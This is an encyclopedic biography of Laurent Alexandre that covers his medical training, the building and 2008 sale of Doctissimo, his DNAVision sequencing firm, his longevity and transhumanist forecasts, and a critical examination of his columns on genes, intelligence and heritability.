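# Laurent Alexandre: career of a French urologist, health-internet founder and AI commentator

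## Medical training and the building and sale of Doctissimo

Laurent Alexandre is a French urological surgeon and entrepreneur. He founded the company behind Doctissimo, for years the leading French health website, and later bought the Belgian DNA-sequencing firm DNAVision. He has also written and lectured widely on artificial intelligence and transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to extend human life and enhance human abilities. Le Quotidien du médecin, a newspaper for French doctors, described him as divisive but someone people listen to. One lecture in which he raised the prospect of people living for a thousand years drew more than a million views.

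Alexandre came to AI from medicine and business rather than computer science. Aspen France, a discussion forum that featured him at events in 2017 and 2019, introduces him as a surgeon, a graduate of three elite schools, co-founder of Doctissimo and chairman of DNAVision, and mentions last that he has been interested in AI for some years. Much of his authority in the French debate on AI therefore comes from his earlier career. Press profiles of that career tend to repeat one another, and company filings are more reliable on several points, including the money.

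### A surgeon at three other schools

Alexandre qualified as a urologist, a surgeon of the urinary tract and the male reproductive organs, but according to Le Quotidien du médecin he did not practise surgery for long. He went on to study at Sciences Po, the Paris institute of political studies; HEC Paris, a leading business school, where he took an MBA; and the École nationale d'administration (ENA), which trained France's senior civil servants until the government replaced it in 2022. Going from Sciences Po to ENA was the classic route to the top of the French state, but surgeons rarely took it.

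Profiles list the degrees in different orders. Le Quotidien du Pharmacien, in *Laurent Alexandre, une personnalité multifacette* (2014), lists Sciences Po, ENA and HEC, while Aspen France puts HEC before ENA. These lists may not be chronological. Le Quotidien du médecin recounts his studies in sequence and puts ENA last, so it is better evidence of the order, though none of the three dates any of the degrees. All three report that he holds them. He did not go on to a career in public administration.

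Sources also differ on his training, and this discrepancy has more bearing on his later subjects. Aspen France and Le Quotidien du Pharmacien both call him a neurobiologist by training as well as a surgeon, but name no degree or laboratory. Le Quotidien du médecin mentions only urology. *Diffusion de l'information et médiation dans le domaine de la santé* (Vercher and Touboul, 2008), a study of his website by two communication researchers at the University of Lyon 2, calls him a surgeon and a health economist, and the latter label fits the business he started.

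### Medcost, 1994 to 2007

Alexandre founded Medcost in December 1994. According to Vercher and Touboul, it was the first French company to specialise in internet and intranet services for health care, and medcost.fr, which it opened in 1995, was the first French website devoted to medicine. At first, Medcost served organisations rather than the public. It sold them web projects, managed clinical trials online, and ran the computer systems for coordinated care networks, in which practitioners treating the same patient share an electronic record. It also advised clients on health economics, its original business. Alexandre was well placed to sell to this market because he was a surgeon who had also studied management and public administration.

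In 2000 Medcost listed on the Nouveau Marché, the Paris stock exchange's section for young growth companies, and launched Doctissimo.fr for the general public. Le Quotidien du médecin reports that Alexandre was inspired by an American medical site, which it does not name.

Whether Alexandre is called the "founder" or a "co-founder" depends partly on whether one means the company, Medcost, or the website, Doctissimo. Vercher and Touboul name him alone as the founder of Medcost. Le Quotidien du Pharmacien also credits him alone with founding the website, while Aspen France calls him a "co-founder". French accounts usually name his partner as Claude Malhuret, a doctor and politician who had led Médecins sans frontières and served as a junior minister for human rights in the 1980s. Vercher and Touboul date the site to 2000, but some accounts give 1999, perhaps because work on it began then.

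Alexandre signed Medcost's *Rapport du Président du Conseil d'administration* (2007), a governance report on the 2005 financial year, as chairman and chief executive. The other directors at the end of 2005 were Thierry Dispot, Cédric Tournay and Alexandre Boucherot. Malhuret was not on the board at that point, when the site was about to become profitable, but this does not show who had the idea in 1999 or 2000. Tournay was also deputy chief executive and, according to the report, had the same powers as Alexandre to act for the company. When the media group Lagardère bought the business in 2008, it counted Tournay among the founders. "Founder of Doctissimo" is fair shorthand for Alexandre's role in the company, but it leaves out people who mattered if it is taken to mean that he built the website alone.

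The accounts show that success came slowly, though profiles also tend to skip from the launch to the sale. In 2005, five years after the stock market listing, the group had revenue of €4.76 million and an operating loss of €1.07 million. Consumer publishing brought in less than half of that revenue. Medcost's *Résultats Annuels 2006* (2007) reports revenue of €8.65 million, an operating profit of €640,000 and a net profit of €74,000. The monthly audience of the Doctissimo network doubled from 2.4 million visitors in December 2005 to 4.8 million in February 2007. Because the costs of running the sites had meanwhile levelled off, the revenue the company needed per monthly visitor to break even fell from €0.12 in February 2006 to €0.07 in December.

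Health-economics consulting had shrunk to less than a tenth of Medcost's revenue, so the company decided to sell it. It also put on hold a subsidiary, D3P, whose future depended on decisions by the public body in charge of France's planned national patient record. That left advertising on its own sites and contract publishing, in which it produced websites for clients. On 1 July 2007, Medcost renamed itself Doctissimo, after its website.

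### How the site made money

Vercher and Touboul's study dates from just after the name change. They combine business data with a close reading of the site's pages, and describe the mechanism in stages.

When someone searches online for a word such as "asthma", "cancer" or "skin problem", Doctissimo.fr appears among the first three or four results because the company has worked hard on its ranking. The link leads to an article. A medical encyclopaedia and other permanent reference pages, which are not much advertised but always available in the side menu, give the site scientific respectability. Popular pieces with headlines written as questions or exclamations, seasonal features and pictures aimed mostly at women give people a reason to stay. The researchers call all this content a *produit d'appel*, a retail term for a product that draws customers into a shop.

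Every article page links to the forums at the top and again at the bottom, often with a follow-up question to the article. Anyone can read the forums without registering, but the threads are hard to follow from outside because messages overlap and quote each other, which gives curious readers some reason to sign up and join in. Members write the content. By mid-April 2008, the forums held more than 100 million messages and had nearly 1.5 million members. Members earned titles for the number of messages they posted: "regular" at 50, "bronze" at 300, and a title of honour at 50,000. In late 2007, the company bought the firm that made the forum software, MesDiscussions.

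The forums cost very little to run. The site listed three moderators, who removed offending messages after publication. Unpaid volunteers, who had to submit a CV to apply, kept conversations going when traffic slowed. New messages attracted more visitors, and the company sold access to this audience to advertisers such as L'Oréal and Danone. Some advertisements filled the screen for several seconds before the article appeared, and one link in the food and health section led only to a subscription form for a Danone newsletter. Vercher and Touboul report that Alexandre described the model as a very large audience, which created a great deal of advertising space, combined with a low-cost structure.

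Their study does not measure how many readers moved from articles to forums. Later figures suggest that the forums were at least as big a draw as the articles. In a presentation on health information given after the sale, Doctissimo (2011) counted 5 million visits a month to its health articles and 9.5 million to its health forum. The gap was wider for medicines, with about 2 million visits to the editorial pages and 8.5 million to the forums. Although the site leaned on its medical credentials, people looking for information about a drug went mostly to what other patients had written. Members were posting more than 150,000 messages a day, overseen by five paid moderators and 80 volunteers.

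Vercher and Touboul write that turning health into merchandise in this way reduced the site's legitimacy among health professionals, even as its audience grew. They also suggest, without having tested it, that users trusted the site partly because its management included doctors.

### The 2007 accounts

In 2007 advertising became Doctissimo's main source of revenue. *Chiffre d'affaires 2007*, the company's revenue statement of 11 February 2008, breaks down the year's revenue as follows.

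| Revenue, thousands of euros | 2006 | 2007 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online advertising | 4,006 | 8,366 | +108.8% |
| Contract publishing | 2,461 | 2,964 | +20.4% |
| Continuing activities, total | 6,467 | 11,330 | +75.2% |
| Consulting and D3P | 2,119 | 88 | |
| Other income | 68 | 53 | |
| Whole group | 8,654 | 11,471 | +32.6% |

Advertising made up 73% of the group's €11.47 million revenue in 2007. Total revenue grew by 32.6% from 2006. But consulting and D3P had brought in €2.1 million in 2006 and almost nothing in 2007, because management had wound them down. Excluding them from both years, revenue grew by 75.2%. An investor estimating 2008 revenue would reasonably prefer the higher rate, since there was nothing left to wind down.

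Lagardère's announcement of the purchase gave 2007 revenue as €11.47 million, "up 75%", but the revenue was for the whole group and the growth rate was only for its continuing operations. The line above gave 2006 revenue as €8.65 million, so the group's revenue rose by about a third.

Profit rose more sharply than revenue. The company reported an operating margin above 40% for 2007, up from 7.4% in 2006, which implies an operating profit of roughly €4.6 million. It described a scissors effect, in which advertising revenue climbs while costs stay flat or rise slightly. The figures support this, although a 40% margin implies that costs fell from €8 million in 2006 to about €6.9 million, partly because D3P had been put on hold. When the founders sold, advertising revenue had more than doubled without a comparable rise in spending, and in the last quarter it was growing at 140% a year.

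### What Lagardère paid, and to whom

Lagardère's *Agreement to acquire Doctissimo, France's leading provider of websites for women* (2008), published on 22 February, announced that the group's internet subsidiary would buy 53.38% of the capital from the founders at €30.50 a share, valuing the company at €138 million. That was twelve times Doctissimo's 2007 revenue and about thirty times its operating profit. The price was only 7.4% above the previous day's close, so investors had already been valuing the company at close to €130 million.

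Lagardère had its own reasons to pay a high price. The network of six sites had 7.2 million visitors a month, and the purchase made the group, which already owned the websites of *Elle* and *Psychologies*, the largest French publisher of websites for women. In March, Lagardère (2008) added that the deal had put it a year ahead of schedule on its digital revenue target. It also wanted the founders' skill at attracting search traffic. Tournay was to run Doctissimo as chief executive inside the group. Vercher and Touboul, writing that spring, already referred to Alexandre as its former head.

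Lagardère then offered the other shareholders the same price. The offer opened on 2 May, and by its close on 22 May the group held 89.31% of the capital (*Standing market offer for the shares of Doctissimo*, 2008). Doctissimo owned another 8.49%. Lagardère forced the sale of the remainder, and the shares left the Paris exchange on 9 July.

Le Quotidien du médecin reports that the site sold for €140 million and that Alexandre received half. Lagardère's annual report, *Reference Document 2008*, supports the total, giving €140 million as the cost of acquiring Doctissimo, though Le Quotidien du Pharmacien puts it at €139 million. But that total covers the shares of outside investors as well as those of the founders.

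At Lagardère's valuation of €138 million, the founders' 53.38% block was worth about €74 million. The exact sum depends on which shares are counted. According to Lagardère's *Compulsory squeeze-out procedure for the shares of Doctissimo* (2008), the 4,324,019 shares it held after the offer were 89.31% of the capital, which implies a total of about 4.84 million shares. At €30.50 each, they come to nearly €148 million, or €135 million without the shares Doctissimo itself owned. If the founders' percentage refers to the full count, their block was worth up to €79 million.

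To have received €70 million out of that, Alexandre would have needed to own between 89% and 95% of the founders' shares, leaving very little for Tournay and anyone else in the group. That is possible, because he had started the company and still ran it at the end of 2005, and so probably had the largest holding. But it seems more likely that somebody read that the founders had sold half of the company and changed "the founders" to "the founder". Lagardère's announcement gives only the founders' combined stake. Any breakdown by person would be in the offer document that the AMF, the French market regulator, registered on 29 April 2008 under number 08-078. Without that breakdown, €70 million is best treated as close to the most he could have received for the founders' shares, before tax. He went on to buy DNAVision and invest in start-ups.

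### The resale of 2018

Lagardère kept Doctissimo for ten years, then sold it to the television group TF1 in July 2018. MergerLinks' *DOCTISSIMO SAS / TELEVISION FRANCAISE 1 SA / LAGARDERE SCA / Acquisition / Private* (2018) lists the deal without a price, but one can be estimated because Lagardère was selling its medical appointments platform, MonDocteur, at the same time. Le Quotidien du médecin's *Doctolib s'offre MonDocteur* (2018) valued the two businesses together at €60 million and MonDocteur at around €45 million. That leaves about €15 million for Doctissimo, roughly a ninth of the 2008 valuation. Both inputs are round press figures, so the estimate could be off by several million either way, but it would still be far below the 2008 valuation.

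The low price in 2018 does not by itself prove that €138 million was too much in 2008, since an owner also collects ten years of profits. If Doctissimo had kept earning €4.6 million a year, as in 2007, ten years of profits plus the resale would have brought in about €61 million, less than half of what Lagardère spent. To recover its money from the site alone, the group needed profits to grow strongly for years. The 2008 price made sense if the group expected such growth, which looked reasonable after the last quarter of 2007.

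Doctissimo's business model already had two visible weaknesses. It depended on search engines for its readers, and in 2011 the company still presented its frequent first place on Google as a strength. It also depended on advertisers, who moved much of their online spending to Google and Facebook over the following decade. Lagardère took on these risks in 2008. The founders had sold for cash seven months before Lehman Brothers collapsed, after a year in which the company's advertising revenue had doubled.

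## Genome sequencing and the prediction of much longer lives

Alexandre used money from the Doctissimo sale to buy DNAVision, a laboratory in Charleroi, southern Belgium, that sequences DNA for other organisations. According to its *About Us*, the firm began in May 2004 with expertise from the Université libre de Bruxelles and serves the pharmaceutical, food and biotechnology industries. It also advertises to university researchers and health professionals. Its genome sequencing service includes advice on study design, quality checks on each sample and preparation of the DNA for the machines, according to DNAVision's *DNA/RNA NextGen Sequencing*. Win Health, a blog on the health industry in Wallonia, reported that DNAVision was among the first laboratories in Europe to be accredited for exome sequencing under ISO 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories.

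Le Quotidien du Pharmacien dates the purchase of DNAVision to 2010 but gives no price. Belgian companies must publish changes of director in the official gazette, the *Moniteur belge*, so its notices would be better evidence for the date. Zonebourse's business profile *Jean-Pol Detiffe* names Detiffe as DNAVision's founder and dates his start of OncoDNA, a cancer-testing company, to November 2012, though these details need confirmation from a stronger source. Press articles from the following years call Alexandre DNAVision's *président* (chairman). Another business profile, Signumi's *DNAVision*, still lists him and Guy Helin as its two directors in 2026.

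DNAVision calls itself the leading European DNA analysis company, but its accounts, as reproduced in Companyweb's *Dnavision (SA)* and by Signumi, are those of a very small firm.

| Year | Gross margin (€) | Net loss (€) | Equity (€) | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 59,318 | 234,691 | −508,026 | 5.7 |
| 2021 | 106,004 | 143,300 | −651,326 | 4.6 |
| 2022 | 38,699 | 103,712 | −755,038 | 2.8 or 4.6 |
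| 2023 | 38,257 | 26,071 | −781,109 | 2 |
| 2024 | 44,995 | 24,981 | −806,089 | 2 |

Gross margin here is roughly sales minus supplies and outside services, before wages. The two sites agree wherever they overlap, except on the number of staff in 2022. At the end of 2024 the company owed €859,000 and had assets of €53,000, so it survives because its creditors are willing to wait. The figures do not identify the creditors, though some of the debt may be a shareholder's loan. They also do not show how the firm was doing in the early 2010s, when Alexandre was making his best-known forecasts.

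### Reading DNA and finding the mutation

Alexandre could explain the science clearly and soberly. In an interview, Le Quotidien du médecin asked him, then head of DNAVision, about a study of 250 patients with rare neurological diseases that the usual examinations had not explained.

He said doctors usually sequenced one gene at a time. That works when the symptoms point to a particular gene. Otherwise, a laboratory can spend a long time guessing, because humans have about 21,000 genes. The researchers had instead read the exome, the coding part of all those genes, which makes up 1.5 to 2% of the genome. The whole genome has 3 billion letters, most of them in stretches whose function biologists understand much less well.

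Each method yields a list of places where the patient's DNA differs from a reference. Everyone carries thousands of such differences, and most do no harm. The laboratory therefore has to compare the list with international databases of known variants, discard the harmless ones and work out which of the rest could cause this patient's illness. This is why Alexandre praised the study's search algorithm. He said others had already used the method, but never on a series of 250 patients, and he saw this as the beginning of industrial sequencing for unexplained disease.

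He was much less hopeful about treatment. He said a drug that acts on the faulty gene exists only in "extremely rare" cases. Everyone else would have to wait for gene therapy, and he stressed how hard it is to get corrective DNA into the body and to find a virus to carry it. A therapy that supplies a working gene is better suited to a disease such as cystic fibrosis, where a protein is missing, than to the diseases under study, where a new mutation in one of the two copies of a gene produces a toxic protein.

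This interview contains a good argument against his own longer-range forecasts. Cheaper sequencing lowers the cost of listing genetic differences, but it does little to help interpret them and does not help deliver a repaired gene to a patient's cells.

### The price of a genome

Alexandre was right to stress how far the price of sequencing had fallen. In *De l'ADN sur ordonnance*, published in Le Quotidien du médecin in about 2013, Patrick Wincker of the French sequencing centre Genoscope put the cost of the first human genome, published in 2001, at more than $3 billion. New machines arrived in 2006, and costs dropped sharply from 2007. By the time of the article, sequencing a whole genome cost $10,000 and sequencing the coding regions alone cost $1,000. *Génopole fête ses 15 ans d'innovation pour une médecine personnalisée*, also in Le Quotidien du médecin, reported that the American manufacturer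 Illumina had announced a $1,000 genome in early 2014. By early 2023, Illumina was claiming a price of $200.

Alexandre often said that the cost of sequencing a genome had fallen by a factor of 3 million in ten years. A fall from $3 billion to $1,000 does give that factor, but it took about 13 years, and the $3 billion paid for a whole research programme that had to develop its methods as it went. On those numbers, the price fell by about two-thirds a year until 2014, then by about a sixth a year from 2014 to 2023. The slowdown matters to an argument that rests on exponential progress, and it began soon after he started extrapolating from the curve. At a forum for pharmacists in about 2014, covered in Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *La révolution NBIC aura-t-elle lieu ?*, he expected a $100 genome within months. Nine years later, Illumina's price was still $200. The director of the Génopole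 research park also expected a price of €100 or €200 very soon.

He also told *Le Quotidien du médecin* that by 2020 whole-genome analysis would have replaced gene-by-gene tests, and sequencing a fetus from its mother's blood would cost less than $500, analysis included. In *Les robots font-ils l'amour ?* (Alexandre and Besnier, 2016), a debate in book form, Alexandre expects this prenatal test to spread widely before 2025. Laboratories still test single genes, and whole-genome sequencing of the fetus has not become routine. He was more accurate about the general trend toward wider use of sequencing. *Le séquençage de l'ADN humain* (2025), a geneticist's article in *médecine/sciences*, describes in its subtitle how sequencing went from a slightly disappointing Grail to a commonplace but essential tool.

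While Alexandre was predicting that everyone would have their genome read, he chaired DNAVision, a company that sequenced genomes. The reporter for Le Quotidien du médecin wondered whether this was a futuristic vision or an industrialist's dream. The press regularly introduced him as DNAVision's chairman, so readers could fairly ask the same question. His commercial interest was mixed, however, because falling prices bring a laboratory more customers but reduce what it can charge each of them. The maker of the machines also held much of the power in the market. *Séquençage de l'ADN* (2025), also in *médecine/sciences*, describes a decade of near-monopoly by Illumina, whose sequencers DNAVision uses, before Roche announced a cheaper rival method. Sequencing became commonplace, as Alexandre had predicted, but DNAVision shrank to two employees.

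### The argument of "La mort de la mort"

Alexandre published *La mort de la mort* ("The death of death") in 2011 and spent the following years presenting its thesis to doctors, pharmacists and the general public. The rough summary below is based on those talks and interviews, in some of which he refers to later events.

1. Nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, together called NBIC, are advancing exponentially, and they converge, so that progress in one speeds up the others.
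2. Medicine becomes a data industry. Genomes and sensors will make the medical record a million times larger, and economic value will move from drugs to the algorithms that interpret it.
3. Technology companies take power from doctors, who cannot process data on that scale. Within 15 or 20 years doctors will have the role that nurses have now and will sign prescriptions written by machines.
4. People live far longer, because these companies have money, talent and the declared aim of defeating death.

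His main example was Google, which created the biotechnology company Calico in 2013 to work on ageing. Alexandre told Le Quotidien du Pharmacien that only Google could handle the 10,000 billion pieces of information in one person's sequence. It is unclear what he was counting, since a genome has 3 billion letters and even reading each one thirty times would produce only 90 billion.

Alexandre promised immortality in the near future in the subtitle of his lecture *Le recul de la mort* ("The retreat of death"). His talk about living to 1,000 made him widely known. He repeated the claim to Le Quotidien du médecin, saying that living to 200 would soon be "banal" and that some of us might reach 1,000.

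In the same interview, he supported the forecast by saying that when we age by a year, we come only nine months closer to death. This is the old French trend, in which life expectancy grew by about three months a year. At that pace, life expectancy would rise by about nine years between the mid-2010s and 2050, but he promised "a few decades" by then. For his forecast to come true, life expectancy would have to grow more than twice as fast.

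### What happened to lifespans and genomic medicine

The trend slowed instead. Between 2011 and 2024, French life expectancy at birth rose by about a year and a half for men and well under a year for women, whereas gains of three months a year would have added more than three years. Covid-19 accounts for part of the shortfall, but the slowdown began before it. The widest gaps in lifespan in France also have little to do with genomics. Atlantico's *Et si les différences d'espérance de vie entre riches et pauvres* (2025), an interview with Alexandre and one other person, discussed national statistics office figures showing a gap of more than ten years between rich and poor men. The rival explanations were social conditions and individual behaviour.

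Genomic medicine has done best where a single gene or tumour causes the illness. Le Quotidien du médecin reported that about 55,000 French cancer patients had molecular tests on their tumours in 2011 to see whether they could have a targeted drug, and that about 15 such drugs existed. Women with a faulty BRCA1 or BRCA2 gene could have closer screening or preventive surgery. Alexandre wrote a second book on this subject, *La défaite du cancer* ("The defeat of cancer"), and his optimism about cancer is better supported than his optimism about ageing. His promise of gene therapy for 2020 was also partly fulfilled. He had pointed to early trials in Leber congenital amaurosis, an inherited form of blindness, and American regulators approved a treatment for one form of it in 2017, followed by European regulators in 2018.

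The geneticist Jean-Louis Mandel said in the same article that there were very few real uses in predicting common diseases or personalising their treatment, and that these would take a long time. Alexandre's business forecast, that genomics would turn blockbuster drugs into niche products, has also fared poorly. The consumer genetics company 23andMe, one of his examples of Google's reach, filed for bankruptcy in 2025, while obesity drugs taken by millions became some of the best-selling medicines ever. His claims about machines and doctors have held up better. In a recent interview, *Les politiques sont perdus face à l'IA*, he says that AI already treats patients better than doctors do in some fields.

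Alexandre gave his fullest reply to sceptics after IRMES, a French institute for biomedical research on sport, published a study arguing that human longevity had reached a ceiling. In *Une étude « absurde », selon le Dr Laurent Alexandre*, published by Le Quotidien du médecin, he accepts that the present limit is about 120 years. He compares the study to an imagined forecast from 1830 that nobody would ever travel on land faster than a galloping horse. Both, he argues, are scientifically sound but leave out technology. He says people in the Middle Ages were stuck at a barrier of 35 years for a thousand years.

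The horse is a good analogy, but the Middle Ages is a bad one because the medieval figure of 35 years was an average and the 120-year limit is a maximum. The average was low because so many children died, and plenty of medieval adults lived well past it. French life expectancy was 25 in the early eighteenth century, when half of all children died young, and it has more than tripled since, according to the foreword to Lemaitre's *La vieillesse en 2050* (2024). Saving children raises the average greatly without making anyone live to 130. Alexandre also claims that scientists in 1990 did not expect anyone to sequence human DNA before 2100, but the Human Genome Project started that year with a plan to finish in 15 years, and it finished early.

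Jean-François Toussaint, who spoke for the study, answered him in Le Quotidien du médecin's *Une réfutation non scientifique, selon le Pr Jean-François Toussaint*. He dismissed Alexandre as a man of letters who had never published a peer-reviewed paper to support his theses, and called nanotechnology hot air that had yet to treat a single disease. The remark about publications bears on Alexandre's credibility but does not show that the ceiling will hold. The remark about nanotechnology goes too far, because cancer patients have received drugs packed in microscopic fat bubbles since the 1990s, though these are still a long way from the cell-repairing "nano-motors" in Alexandre's reply.

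*Vivre 200 ans reste plausible, pas l'immortalité, selon une étude* (Montor, 2026) reports a newer estimate that comes closer to testing his numbers. Researchers at the Skolkovo Institute in Russia modelled how long people would live if medicine removed every other major cause of ageing and only DNA mutations went on accumulating. The median lifespan was between 146 and 194 years, with the heart and brain as the weakest points. Even under those generous assumptions, fewer than half of people would reach 200, and the median is far below 1,000. Alexandre could consistently reply that he expects medicine to repair DNA and replace organs as well, but his forecast would then depend on treatments that nobody has yet developed.

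### How far he is a transhumanist

CNRS Le Journal's *Transhumanisme*, an opinion piece on the site of France's national research organisation, calls Alexandre a zealous apostle of transhumanism and accuses transhumanists of an "economy of promises", in which talk of immortality attracts investment. The geneticist Axel Kahn, another critic, called him the movement's ardent champion, according to Le Quotidien du médecin. Yet the same newspaper also reported that Alexandre kept his distance from transhumanist theses and spoke of "the barbarians of new technology". In Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *La préservation du cerveau humain, objectif ultime de Google*, he describes transhumanism from outside, as the ideology behind Google's research, and asks how far people will let Silicon Valley manipulate their brains.

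Alexandre plainly favours longer life and stronger bodies, and on these subjects he is a transhumanist in the ordinary sense of the word, whatever distance he keeps from the movement. He told the philosopher Besnier that he supports the culture of innovation, that the line between repairing and augmenting people will disappear, and that a vaccinated person is already an augmented one. In his reply to the longevity study, he described the debate as one between "bio-progressives" and "bio-conservatives", and accused the latter of a fundamentalist religious outlook.

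Alexandre predicts that parents will move from screening embryos for disease to choosing the most gifted ones. He expects countries that allow this to gain an advantage, a claim tied to his views on genes and intelligence. He is less keen on such technologies than his forecasts alone suggest. He calls the return of eugenics a political bomb that went unnoticed, and says he is sorry about it. He also expects that brain implants may seem desirable to the next generation, but warns of a world halfway between *1984* and *Brave New World*.

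Alexandre is partly to blame for the confusion, because he tends to move from "this will happen" to "we had better take part". In a 2018 debate with the biologist Jacques Testart, reported in Gènéthique's *Jacques Testart vs Laurent Alexandre* (2018), he granted that science creates as many problems as it solves, said he did not think anyone could stop it, and urged massive investment so as not to fall behind. If the technology is coming anyway and rivals will profit from it, his regret does not change his advice, which is the same as an enthusiast's. Testart rejected the race itself, answering that a country that fell behind in a race to the edge might have a better chance of surviving.

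## Newspaper columns and the dispute over genes and intelligence

Alexandre made many of his predictions in newspapers and magazines, and he became part-owner of one of them, the French business daily *La Tribune*. The paper went into liquidation and left the newsstands in January 2012. Under new owners, it later started a digital edition that came out at seven in the evening, as readers were leaving the office. Blitz Quotidiano's *La Tribune rinasce digitale* names the paper's publishers as the group France Economie Régions and Alexandre, and Le Quotidien du Pharmacien dates his purchase of shares to 2013. Neither gives the size of his stake. Jean-Christophe Tortora was the chairman, so the purchase does not show that Alexandre had any say over what the paper printed.

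His columns did more for his public voice. By 2018 he had one in the news magazine *L'Express*, and the geneticist Axel Kahn complained in *Le Quotidien du médecin* that he was praising transhumanism in nearly an article a week. The evidence for a column in *Le Monde* is thinner. FemTech's *Alexandre Laurent*, an online directory entry, calls him a columnist there in the 2010s but gives no exact dates. More recently he has often appeared in the online magazine *Atlantico*, mostly answering questions. Its contributor page, *Laurent Alexandre*, lists 123 items and describes him as an expert on how biotechnology will transform humanity.

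French accounts often say that Alexandre helped found the Institut Sapiens, a think tank on technology and society. Les Rencontres Économiques' *Olivier BABEAU* credits the founding to Babeau, a management professor who also chairs the institute, and does not mention Alexandre. Alexandre's role in the founding is therefore uncertain.

### What he wrote about genes and school

Alexandre's most disputed columns were about intelligence. Two of them, both published in *L'Express* in February 2018, are listed in *Revues scientifiques*, a bibliography from the engineering school Mines Paris on the controversy over genes and school results. The headline on 3 February called for encouraging gifted women to have more children, and the headline on 8 February described China as "ultra-transhumanist".

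That spring he wrote a column about David Reich, a Harvard geneticist who had argued in the *New York Times* on 23 March that scientists should talk openly about average genetic differences between populations. The psychotherapy training centre CIFPR reprinted the column and Reich's article in *ARMÉNIE 24 AVRIL, anniversaire de la mise à feu et à sang* (2018). Alexandre spends the first part of the column on French schools. He says France is one of the last countries where most people, including intellectuals, think upbringing alone produces intelligence. Citing Robert Plomin, a psychologist at King's College London, he attributes nearly two-thirds of intellectual differences to genes and about a third to family and schooling. He concludes that equalising opportunity through education is a discouraging task.

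Those proportions seem to be figures for exam results that Alexandre mistakenly applied to intelligence. In 2013 Plomin's team published a twin study of British exam results at 16, which attributed 58% of the differences in results to genes and 36% to the environment twins share. Foucart (2023), in an article for *Le Monde* on the return of hereditarian ideas, quotes the study's conclusion that differences in results are not primarily an index of the quality of teachers or schools. Alexandre's column has almost the same sentence. But exam results also reflect motivation, health and what the school taught, so they are a poor measure of intelligence.

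Alexandre disagreed with Reich about differences between groups. In his column, he feared that racists would use comparisons of IQ by race, recalled that genetics had been used to justify the Holocaust, and said he was fiercely opposed to opening "this Pandora's box". He wrote that scientists should make an exception and put the principle that all human groups are equal ahead of scientific truth.

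This is a strange defence of equality, though, because it suggests that the racists might be right. Reich, by contrast, wrote that no genetic evidence supported the racist stereotypes, and that people should have the same freedoms and opportunities whatever the averages turn out to be. Alexandre also made Reich sound more certain than he was. Reich predicted that genetic influences on cognition "will differ across populations", since the frequencies of genetic variants are rarely identical. Alexandre quoted him in the present tense, as if somebody had already measured the differences.

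Alexandre made his case most fully in a 2023 essay for Revue Politique. One section is headed "Bourdieu avait tout faux, hélas !" ("Bourdieu got it all wrong, alas!"). The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu had traced unequal school results to the cultural advantages of middle-class homes. Alexandre answers that DNA "determines" more than half of our intelligence and 64% of our differences in reading ability. He argues that middle-class children read well because they inherited good genes, and that the books at home have little to do with it. He cites Plomin's work and a remark by the French cognitive scientist Franck Ramus that the most socially disadvantaged people are, on average, also the most genetically disadvantaged.

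The tone is combative. Alexandre writes that right-thinking people reach for garlic and a crucifix when anyone mentions IQ, and that intellectual elites keep the subject taboo out of an unconscious wish to preserve their monopoly of intelligence. The claim about an unconscious wish is untestable, and it lets him treat disagreement as self-interest.

But he thinks society should try to help the less gifted. In an interview with Bloëdt (2018), *La gestion des inégalités intellectuelles*, he said that the welfare state can redistribute money but not IQ points, and called this the main problem of the century. He compared the roughly $100 billion that he thinks the world has spent on breast cancer research since 1960 with the very little it spends on research into teaching. He wanted such research in order to "dynamite" genetic determinism, and argued that people would not fund it as long as they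 denied that the determinism existed.

### The statement in Le Monde

On 25 April 2018, *Le Monde* published a statement against genetic "fake news" by about 20 researchers, including geneticists, neurobiologists and historians of science. They objected to pseudoscientific claims linking genes to intelligence, particularly claims about social class, ethnicity and gender. Their central argument, translated in Biopolitical Times' *French scientists call for stop to “fake news” about genetics and intelligence*, was that, apart from harmful genetic anomalies, researchers had not found variants that undoubtedly create differences in the brain, through a purely biological chain, which then become differences in thinking or behaviour. They added that scientists who made such claims in the name of genetics or neuroscience were breaching scientific ethics, a charge that applies more to working researchers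 than to columnists.

The translated passage names nobody, and Foucart says only that the researchers were responding to "public figures" who had spoken in several media. Le Quotidien du médecin links the statement to Alexandre. It says Kahn signed the statement and describes it as directed against the views of "this 'propagandist'" on the heritability of intelligence. The inner quotation marks suggest that the word is Kahn's, since the newspaper quotes him in the same passage. Given the columns Alexandre had published that winter and spring, he was very probably one of the people the researchers had in mind, but these sources don't establish that the statement was a reply to him alone.

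Alexandre does not seem to have answered it directly, but he kept to his position. Some months later he told Bloëdt that the prevailing belief that schools can remedy all inequality rested on a well-meaning but false diagnosis. The 2023 essay repeats the claim about genes in stronger words.

### What heritability measures

Both sides were arguing about heritability, which is easy to misread. It is the share of the variance in a trait, within a population, that is associated with genetic differences. For example, if the test scores of all the pupils in a country have a variance (the usual measure of spread) of 100, and 50 of that is associated with genetic differences between the pupils, the heritability of the scores is 0.5.

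Heritability describes differences within one population, so it can be zero for a trait that genes control completely. In *L'héritabilité*, the geneticist Dominique de Vienne gives the example of ears. Genes give mammals two ears, and the few animals with fewer have mostly lost one by accident, so almost none of the variation is genetic.

Heritability also does not divide one person's score into genetic and environmental parts. A pupil who scores 20 points above average may have unusual genes and ordinary schooling, ordinary genes and excellent schooling, or some of each, and a heritability of 0.5 fits all three cases. De Vienne singles out the sentence "half of our intelligence is due to our genes" as incoherent. If it were true, cancelling the effect of those genes would leave a person with half an IQ. Alexandre makes the same mistake when he claims that DNA determines more than 50% of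 our intelligence.

Heritability within groups does not show that a gap between them is genetic. Suppose the pupils in two regions are genetically alike and the heritability of IQ is 0.5 in each, but poor teaching in one region lowers every score there by 15 points. Heritability is still 0.5 in both, yet the gap is entirely due to teaching. Alexandre could have made this argument against racist uses of IQ without asking scientists to treat truth as secondary.

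His pessimism about schools has a similar flaw. If better teaching raised every score by 10 points, the spread would not change and heritability would stay at 0.5, although every child had learned more. If the state instead evened out the quality of schools and so halved the environmental variance, total variance would fall from 100 to 75 and heritability would rise to 0.67. High heritability can therefore be a sign that schools have become fairer. Foucart quotes Hervé Perdry, a specialist in the mathematics of the genome, who points out that tuberculosis has a heritability of 70%. Tuberculosis is nevertheless an infection that doctors cure with antibiotics.

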